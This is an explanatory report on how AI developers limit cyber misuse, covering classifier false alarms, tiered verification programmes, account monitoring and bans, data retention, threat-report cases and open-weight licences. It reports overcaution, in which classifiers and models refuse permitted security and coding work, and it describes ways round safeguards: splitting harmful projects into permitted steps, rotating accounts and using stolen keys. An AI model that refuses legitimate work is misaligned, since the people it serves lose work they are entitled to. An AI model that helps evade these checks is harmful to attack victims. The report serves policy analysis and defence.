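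The new classifier caused more false alarms for programmers, though Anthropic did not say how many. Coding is one of the most common uses of these models, so even a small increase in the error rate affects many people. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 1,000 false alarms per million coding requests.

Anthropic reversed part of this later in the summer. The 60 per cent reduction in blocks with Fable 5.1 came partly from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Amazon's researchers had caused a national security dispute by getting Fable 5 to do much the same thing. Requests to search compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model, probably because software owners usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

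Anthropic reports this reduction both as 60 per cent fewer false positives and as around 60 per cent fewer interventions per Claude Code session. The two percentages measure different things, but they would be almost equal if nearly all interventions were false alarms. In the illustrative example, removing 60 per cent of the 9,999 false flags would cut the total number of flags by 59 per cent. Similar figures are therefore to be expected if attackers are rare, but they don't show how many false alarms remain.

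Safeguards still sometimes interrupt work that has little to do with security. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on in OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and gave it a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zeros for this reason on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

The largest improvement has been in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost everything blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, its rules for telling restricted from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic asked outside and internal experts for comments, created new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. In testing, biology-related handovers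 fell by about 85 per cent.

This worked well because many of the blocked requests were easy to recognise as harmless once the rules described them. For example, someone who wants help understanding a blood test is clearly not designing a virus. Fewer harmless requests are this easy to recognise in computer security. Better rules can reduce mistaken blocks for ordinary programmers, but not for defenders whose requests look just like an attacker's.

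## Loosening the limits for verified security professionals

A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who types the same words, but the developer can check the account. If a penetration-testing firm shows that it is a real business with qualified staff and well-protected logins, the developer can lift some blocks for that firm and keep them for everyone else.

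Identity checks help because they can lower the base rate of malicious requests among verified accounts. In the earlier illustration, 20,000 of a million requests concerned security and 100 of those were malicious, or one in 200. Suppose verified accounts send half of the honest security requests and only five of the malicious ones. Then 5 of their 9,955 requests are malicious, or about one in 2,000. Blocking all these requests would stop ten times as many honest requests per malicious one as before, so the developer has a much better reason to allow them. But the five malicious requests would also get through more easily.

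### Anthropic's original single level

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in mid-April 2026. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked its author's work one morning and that Anthropic approved the author's application that afternoon.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had only one level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant published, states that the account will no longer face default blocks on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. An analyst who only needed to confirm that reported flaws were real therefore also had the blocks on red teaming lifted. Ransomware development and bulk data theft stayed blocked, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The programme didn't include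 the Mythos models, which went to a group of organisations securing critical software under a separate scheme, Project Glasswing.

### The three tiers since October

On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes and divided access by type of work. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the generally available models "block most cyber work", and that defenders also need the most powerful capabilities. The table summarises the requirements listed on Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

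| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
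| Evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Also proof of experience in security testing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
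| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The server owner who wants a proof of concept should need only Defense Access. An individual applies with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires more, and the evidence depends on the type of applicant. A testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, and show certifications, published work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

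Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. It expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

Approval at any tier covers independent bug bounty research and work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval for each service it offers. Anthropic currently accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished, reviewed work. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

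Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Some filters remain in every tier, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) overstates what specialists get when it says they accept closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters.

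Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic tested the boundaries between tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack exercises. The classifiers blocked the public model on the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. This is good evidence that the tiers differ as intended on attacks. The test didn't measure how often Defense Access blocks the defensive work it is supposed to allow, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

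### Work that no tier allows

Every tier excludes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, and election interference. Every tier also excludes any request with a stated malicious purpose, though attackers can avoid this exclusion by not stating theirs.

The exclusion of denial-of-service attacks also affects honest testers. Anthropic's usage policy appears to let an engineer flood her own website as a test, but the verification programme makes no such exception. If a bank hires a firm with Red Team Access to test its defences against flooding, the firm must use something other than Claude for that part of the job. Anthropic may have accepted this loss because load-testing products already exist and a flooding tool works just as well against a stranger's website.

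Similarly, the usage policy seems to allow a red team to test a client's backups with imitation ransomware, but Todd reports that Red Team Access still blocks deploying ransomware.

### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began earlier, announcing a pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer blocks on security work, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

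OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI gave this model to the US and British governments' AI testing bodies so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a flaw that was already public. An ordinary account couldn't get a proof of concept for the flaw. For a verified account, the model would write one but wouldn't try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, wrote the proof of concept and tried it on a live system.

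OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red, which gives them models trained specifically for security work. Both names date from August. OpenAI checks applicants' identity, requires legal attestations, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors them. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key to log in.

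Blue removes the outside checks that block requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse. Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests on an ordinary account and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. The small difference between the first two figures suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals were stopping nearly all of these requests.

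### One policy, different refusals

For less advanced work, Daybreak Blue makes a very large difference. The table shows how many tasks the models completed in OpenAI's tests.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary account | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

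With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On the separate test of advanced requests, Astra completed 3.5 per cent even with Blue. OpenAI wants this score to be low, because the test consists of the offensive work that it reserves for Red. OpenAI's report on Astra calls these "arbitrary cyber requests", which wrongly suggests that Blue hardly helps.

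All these accounts are subject to the same usage policies. The server owner's proof of concept complies with them whether or not OpenAI has verified her, but Astra completes only about one such task in 40 on an ordinary account, compared with more than nine in ten with Blue. A refusal therefore often depends on what OpenAI knows about the account and is weak evidence that the request breaks a rule. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get even less help than ordinary ones, because it applies Astra's stricter boundary to them.

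### What an identity check can't show

Verification shows who holds an account, but not what each task is for. A qualified tester at a reputable firm could use her access to break into her ex-husband's email, and the request might look just like her usual work. OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. The two companies check identity fairly thoroughly, but for targets and permission they rely largely on the customer's word. For example, an in-house team confirms that it gets approval for every test before those tests have taken place.

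Access can also extend beyond the people who need it. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so an accountant gets the same loosened safeguards as the security staff. Larger customers can assign access by role or workspace, but for the two higher tiers they can add only members of the team named in the application. In Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses access if the organisation exceeds its limit.

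The developers respond mainly by monitoring. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the most dangerous categories of help. A verified user also has more to lose, because the developer knows her legal name or her employer's. This should deter an employee tempted to misuse her access, but not someone who has stolen it.

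### Compromised accounts

An account with fewer restrictions is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI's analysis of the threats to Astra lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users.

This is why both programmes require strict login security. Phishing-resistant login typically uses a hardware key or passkey that works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture a usable login. OpenAI gives individual members only standard access to Astra unless they turn on its advanced account security. Anthropic's requirement to replace access keys, which programs use in place of a password, limits how long a stolen key works.

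Seven days is still a long time for an agent that can run continuously. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and build a working exploit, and 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access too, and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Anthropic's console checks some of these controls automatically and keeps a workspace inactive until they are in place. For others, such as background checks, the organisation only has to attest that it has them. None of these controls helps much if an intruder takes over the computer of a tester who has already logged in.

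### Small firms and independent researchers

The strictest checks favour organisations with plenty of paperwork. An individual, however skilled, can get only Defense Access from Anthropic. If she sets up a firm, it can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation or a recent vulnerability credit in the firm's name. Without either, the firm needs at least two certified testers, which rules out a one-person firm, as well as a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and proof of recent work.

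Independent testers may be worse off than they were before October. Under the original programme, one approval could lift the blocks on basic penetration testing, but the same work with the newest models requires Red Team Access. Bug bounty hunters can still use Defense Access to check whether a flaw is real, but they can't apply for the tier that covers exploit development.

Where someone lives can matter as well. OpenAI is restricting access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, which presumably also excludes honest defenders there.

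The developers have tried to reduce these problems. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. Todd notes that Defense Access is open to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. OpenAI reports that it has approved 2,000 organisations. After attacks on water systems, it offered US states and water utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

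Both companies also help defenders who never apply. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free security scans and sends engineers to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company supplies its models to security companies, which build them into products that other organisations already use. A small hospital may well be better off with such a product than with a powerful model that its staff have no time to operate.

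These defenders also need to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many they had patched. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined a separate source, Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had reported, only 2,736 appeared in the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, according to Todd. More scanning could give a volunteer maintainer a longer list of known flaws but no more time to repair them.

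### Who decides who counts as a defender

These programmes give AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that more than 200 companies and governments had it by June. A security company without access has to compete with rivals that have it. Axios also points out that selective access lets the developers make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping those capabilities away from attackers.

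OpenAI had addressed this objection in April, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use clear, objective criteria, such as the identity checks banks make, and to automate the decisions over time. Government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

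Published criteria make decisions more predictable and favouritism easier to spot. But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and at first it offered Daybreak access to Astra to only a limited set of organisations. Anthropic partly avoids judging applicants itself by accepting credentials from outside bodies, such as professional accreditors. This makes its decisions less arbitrary, but any unfairness in how those bodies choose their members carries over into them.

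Governments can also overrule the companies. When the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it cut off even defenders whom Anthropic had already approved. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter against the restrictions. The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". The government's role in reviewing Specialized Access gives it a more orderly way to influence who gets the most permissive models. A European grid operator that wants this access must therefore undergo a review involving a foreign government.

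### Government contracts

Verified professionals have fewer requests blocked, but the usage policy still applies to them in full. A government agency can negotiate changes to the policy, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to the agency's public mission and legal authorities if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the potential harm.

According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company decides whether to grant a government agency an exception by considering whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. Anthropic may allow lawful foreign intelligence analysis, for example. In the December 2025 version of the page, the ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to these customers,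 and exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels in Anthropic's safety framework.

The word "malicious" is hard to apply to a state's actions. An intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign network may have full authority under its own country's law, but it won't have the network owner's permission, and most of the usage policy's ban on computer attacks depends on that permission. The current policy lets Anthropic adapt restrictions to an agency's legal authorities and doesn't list any restrictions that must stay, so it is unclear whether a contract could allow such a break-in.

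## Finding and banning accounts that break the rules

Verified professionals can still misuse their access, and most users never apply for verification. Developers therefore also monitor account activity over time and restrict or close accounts that seem to be breaking the rules.

### Harmful projects made of permitted steps

Real-time classifiers check only the content available while the user waits, so they may miss a harmful project whose individual steps are all allowed.

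In August, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a hypothetical user who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that each question looks like ordinary research when read separately. Students, system administrators and penetration testers ask all of these questions, so a developer that blocked them would have to stop teaching people about computer security.

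A developer can link conversations from one account if it has kept them. Linking different accounts takes evidence that the same people control them, such as the same unusual instructions in each. If an attacker uses several companies' models, no single developer has the whole record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, alongside ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

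Looking at more than one request also makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose the classifier from the earlier illustration, which is right 99 per cent of the time, checks requests from a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. The table shows what happens if the developer waits for several flags in a row, assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent.

| Flags in a row | Attackers' accounts | Other accounts | Chance that a flagged account is an attacker's |
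|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

If the developer waits for a third flag before banning an account, it misses only two more attackers and clears nearly all the honest users. Counting flags filters out random errors, but it doesn't help people whom the classifier misjudges consistently. In practice, a penetration tester might collect three flags in a morning because the classifier makes the same mistake about her each time.

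### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI sets risk thresholds for activity in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. When an account reaches one, OpenAI may start a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person examines the account. The signals can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale.

OpenAI's response depends on the product and how serious the case looks. It may only monitor the account more closely, or move it to a more restrictive setting. It may prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which makes sense if the suspicious activity is a penetration tester's work. It can also withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities, and in the most serious cases it suspends or bans the account.

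OpenAI may act against dual-use work too, if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. A user can therefore lose access over requests that the usage policy allows individually. This is hard to avoid if OpenAI wants to catch harmful projects made up of permitted steps, but it means that users can't tell from the policy alone what might get them banned. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

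Customers who use OpenAI's most capable cyber models through its API can temporarily lose access while the company reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers to contact support if they think this is a mistake and need access back before a seven-day period ends. A week without access could seriously delay a defender investigating an intrusion.

Anthropic bans accounts for reasons that include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and sign-ups from places it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, software must make most of the decisions. The total covers bans for every reason, so it doesn't show how many involved computer attacks.

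Over the same six months, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be much higher or lower than 11 per cent, because fraudsters with hundreds of disposable accounts have no reason to appeal and honest users may give up.

### Banning one user of another company's product

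Many people use these models through another company's product. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant based on an OpenAI model to 50,000 programmers, and one of them starts using it to plan break-ins. All the requests reach OpenAI under the company's account. If OpenAI can't tell the programmers apart, it has to either let the attacker continue or cut off everyone who uses the product.

A safety identifier, a code that the company attaches to each request to show which end user sent it, avoids this choice. The company can make the code by scrambling the user's email address, which lets OpenAI distinguish users without learning who they are. OpenAI can then suspend a single user after warnings and a human review. If the company doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Vercel, which runs a service that passes requests on to several developers' models, describes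 the same arrangement for Anthropic and Meta in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

Identifiers are optional and depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI warns that a block works only if the company stops the blocked user from opening a new account. Each company also creates its own identifiers, so someone who spreads a project over three products may look like three people.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI may block an identifier completely after a high-confidence violation, and it currently has no way to unblock one. Someone blocked by mistake would need a new identifier, which the company is supposed to prevent.

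### Customers whose data developers don't keep

A developer can connect requests that arrive days apart only if it keeps them. But some business customers, particularly in regulated industries, have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it misses the most sophisticated misuse, which can involve many sessions and accounts. Stolen access keys are also harder to notice, because a thief looks like the customer unless someone can compare the new activity with the old.

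With Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on all its Mythos-class models, including for customers who previously had zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If an attacker works slowly and none of the early steps is flagged, the records of those steps could be deleted before the attack is complete.

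Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer's data stays on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and report the category and severity of any suspected misuse to OpenAI, without showing its staff the text. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September.

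Anthropic soon announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems scan recent traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen keys, then alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use even Fable 5.2 with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. This is the kind of access that Anthropic considered too risky in June, though real-time classifiers still apply and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

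Both compromises make human review harder. OpenAI's staff can act on a warning, but they can't read the conversation to check whether the warning was right unless the customer shares it. With Anthropic's system, the customer's staff can read everything, which should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee. But if the customer is the attacker, it receives the flags about its own activity, and Anthropic has to rely on its automated systems.

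### Two cases from Anthropic's threat report

The best public evidence on what account investigations find comes from the developers' own threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic gives each group it catches a code beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

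GTG-20006 is an espionage group with at least one Russian-speaking member. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. It was especially interested in military drones.

The group used AI at every stage, and its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the automated work. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took a drone company's proprietary software. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Altogether, it used Claude to help extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

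Anthropic suspects that the criminals in the second case, GTG-50014, are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. By breaching one software company, they reached the data of about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

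These criminals also stole AI access keys from their victims. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A thief can resell a stolen key or use it at the owner's expense. The activity appears under the owner's name, which hides the attacker, and banning the account would punish a victim of the theft. Anthropic reports that the keys came from its customers' systems and that the criminals never broke into its own.

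Both groups did things that Anthropic's usage policy plainly forbids, such as entering systems without permission and stealing data. Clearer wording wouldn't have stopped them, and neither the model's refusals nor the real-time checks did. Anthropic shut down their access and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies, but by then the victims had lost their data. The company can sometimes intervene earlier in influence operations, because the people behind them use Claude to plan a campaign and write its material before they publish anything.

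All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly limit what these models will do. The finding is encouraging but weak, because Fable came out in June, more than six months into the nine-month period. Many attackers may also have seen no reason to switch to a model whose classifiers were blocking so much security work.

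### How much attackers gained

Anthropic and OpenAI have described attackers' gains differently. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and had not seen OpenAI's models give anyone a new offensive capability. From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, whose activities included hacking, scams and influence operations.

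A month later, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that this practice had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a single French-speaking activist. The activist tracked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

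The two companies disagree less than it first seems. Anthropic also considers the attacks familiar and says none depended on an entirely new technique. But it thinks the economics have changed, because AI now does work that once took a team of skilled people. One breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. "Faster" understates the gain for a person with few skills and no staff, because AI can let them carry out familiar attacks they could never have managed alone.

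Some of Anthropic's cases also went beyond established methods. A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, and the activist used an undocumented flaw. Models had improved in the 11 months between the two reports, so OpenAI's assessment may have been right when it was written.

Neither company can measure precisely how much AI helped these operations. Anthropic judges this uplift by speed, scale and depth, but nobody can rerun the Russian operation without Claude to see how much slower it would have been. A well-funded intelligence service would probably have attacked many of the same targets anyway. The activist's campaign is stronger evidence of uplift, because one person would otherwise have needed a lot of help.

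OpenAI's February 2026 report adds little on hacking, because its cases are scams, influence operations and an attempt to gather information about people in the United States. But OpenAI is unusually open in it about how weak its evidence is. In one case, scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI based this mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and couldn't verify it.

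### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic writes that the misuse cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't be used to estimate how common malicious hacking is on Claude or to describe what an ordinary offender does. A company choosing its own examples may also prefer cases that end with a successful ban, which protect its reputation, and dramatic ones, which advertise how capable its models are. Publishing the cases still gives other developers patterns to look for and may help victims of the same groups recognise an attack.

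Published reports leave out the attackers who were never caught, who probably differ from those who were. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate left his own servers and passwords exposed. A more careful criminal would be harder to find, so the published cases may make attackers look clumsier than they are. Detection also sometimes depends on luck or outside help. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at a group called All Eyes on Wagner.

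The number of bans is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. A developer that bans twice as many accounts as it did last year may have more attackers, or may have become better at finding them. One attacker may also be banned many times, since people who lose an account can open another. Anthropic found influence operators who rotated accounts and concealed their location and identity. It tries to recognise groups it has banned, but someone with a stolen API key can use the system without opening an account.

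Some attackers buy cheap access to Claude from criminal resellers, who often use stolen keys. One reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group called GTG-50021, took customers' money but secretly connected them to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

An attacker can also switch to another developer's model or run one on their own computers. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan to covertly discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without its help. Those status reports also described a much larger programme that ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. OpenAI banned the account but couldn't cut off access to those models.

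## Prohibitions on models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer no longer controls access to that copy and can't screen requests, ban the user, recall the copy or add safeguards to it. The developer can influence how people use the model only through the licence and through what it trained into the model or left out before release.

Some of these models are too big for a home computer. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Many people therefore use such models through hosting companies, and seven already offered K3 on the day Willison wrote. A host can screen requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can try another host or rent hardware and run the model privately.

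### What the licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans creating malicious code, malware or viruses, or helping anyone else to create them. The same item bans anything else that could disable, overburden or interfere with a website or computer system. It comes under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, so it probably doesn't cover an engineer who floods her own website with traffic as a test, although the item's wording alone would. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same item. The Llama 4 version adds a ban on removing the model's safety measures. Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and that person must then delete the model.

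Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models ban generating content for scams, phishing or malware. Google may end the licence and require deletion of the models. It also reserves the right to restrict their use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms, but it has no obvious way to restrict a copy on a computer with no internet connection.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are standard licences that combine free access with a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, an international research project, wrote an influential early one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions in their own terms. The list doesn't mention malware, so only the general item on illegal use can prohibit it. BigCode, a later project that built models for programming, added a ban on malware and other content meant to harm electronic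 systems.

Kimi K3's licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, has no list of forbidden uses. It requires users to comply with applicable laws and regulations, so whether malicious code is banned depends on where the user is. Supplying the same program can be a crime in one country and legal in another, as with the differing British and German laws on hacking tools.

The licence's commercial terms are much more specific. Companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot can realistically enforce these terms because a large hosting company advertises its services and has enough assets to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Moonshot could also use the separate agreements to make large hosts screen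 for misuse, though the licence itself doesn't require this.

Not all Chinese developers take this approach. The licence for an older MiniMax model requires users to follow a separate policy on prohibited uses.

Many other models come with ordinary software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that don't restrict use. Klyman gives Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1 as examples. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its 2025 gpt-oss models. Open-source software, by definition, can't restrict how people use it. Developers may also avoid restrictions because cautious corporate lawyers prefer models without them, or because a ban could deter researchers from testing the model's safety.

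| Licence | Clause on malicious code | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Bans creating it or helping to create it | Meta may end the licence and require deletion |
| Gemma (2024 terms) | Bans generating content for malware | Google may end the licence, require deletion or restrict use |
| BigScience RAIL | None, but bans illegal use | The licensor may restrict use |
| Kimi K3 | None, but use must be lawful | None stated |
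| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | None, since they forbid no use |

In the policies Klyman compared in 2024, open-weight developers listed an average of 24.5 prohibitions, and other developers listed 20. The standard RAIL lists account for part of the difference. Another possible reason is that a long list is less of a burden for a developer that can't enforce it against individual users anyway.

### Whether a court would enforce the restrictions

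A licence can rest on copyright, contract or both. Copyright would help a developer more because it binds even people who never accepted any terms. In 2008 a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence could infringe copyright, but that case concerned code that people had written. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by an automated training process, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects them. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the training, but the numbers have no human author in the usual sense.

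Contract law avoids that question, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Meta can show that a company accepted its terms if the company clicked through them to download Llama. It would have more trouble with someone who got a copy from a stranger and never saw the terms. Klyman cites a similar objection to RAIL, that the person who passes on a model doesn't have to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and the original developer may be unable to sue that user.

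Even a developer with a valid contract might gain little from a lawsuit, because damages for breach normally cover only the losses of the party that sues. If a criminal used Llama to write ransomware and attacked a hospital, Meta might struggle to show that it lost anything. The hospital would suffer the loss, but it has no contract with the criminal. A court could order the criminal to delete the model, but someone already risking prison for extortion is unlikely to obey.

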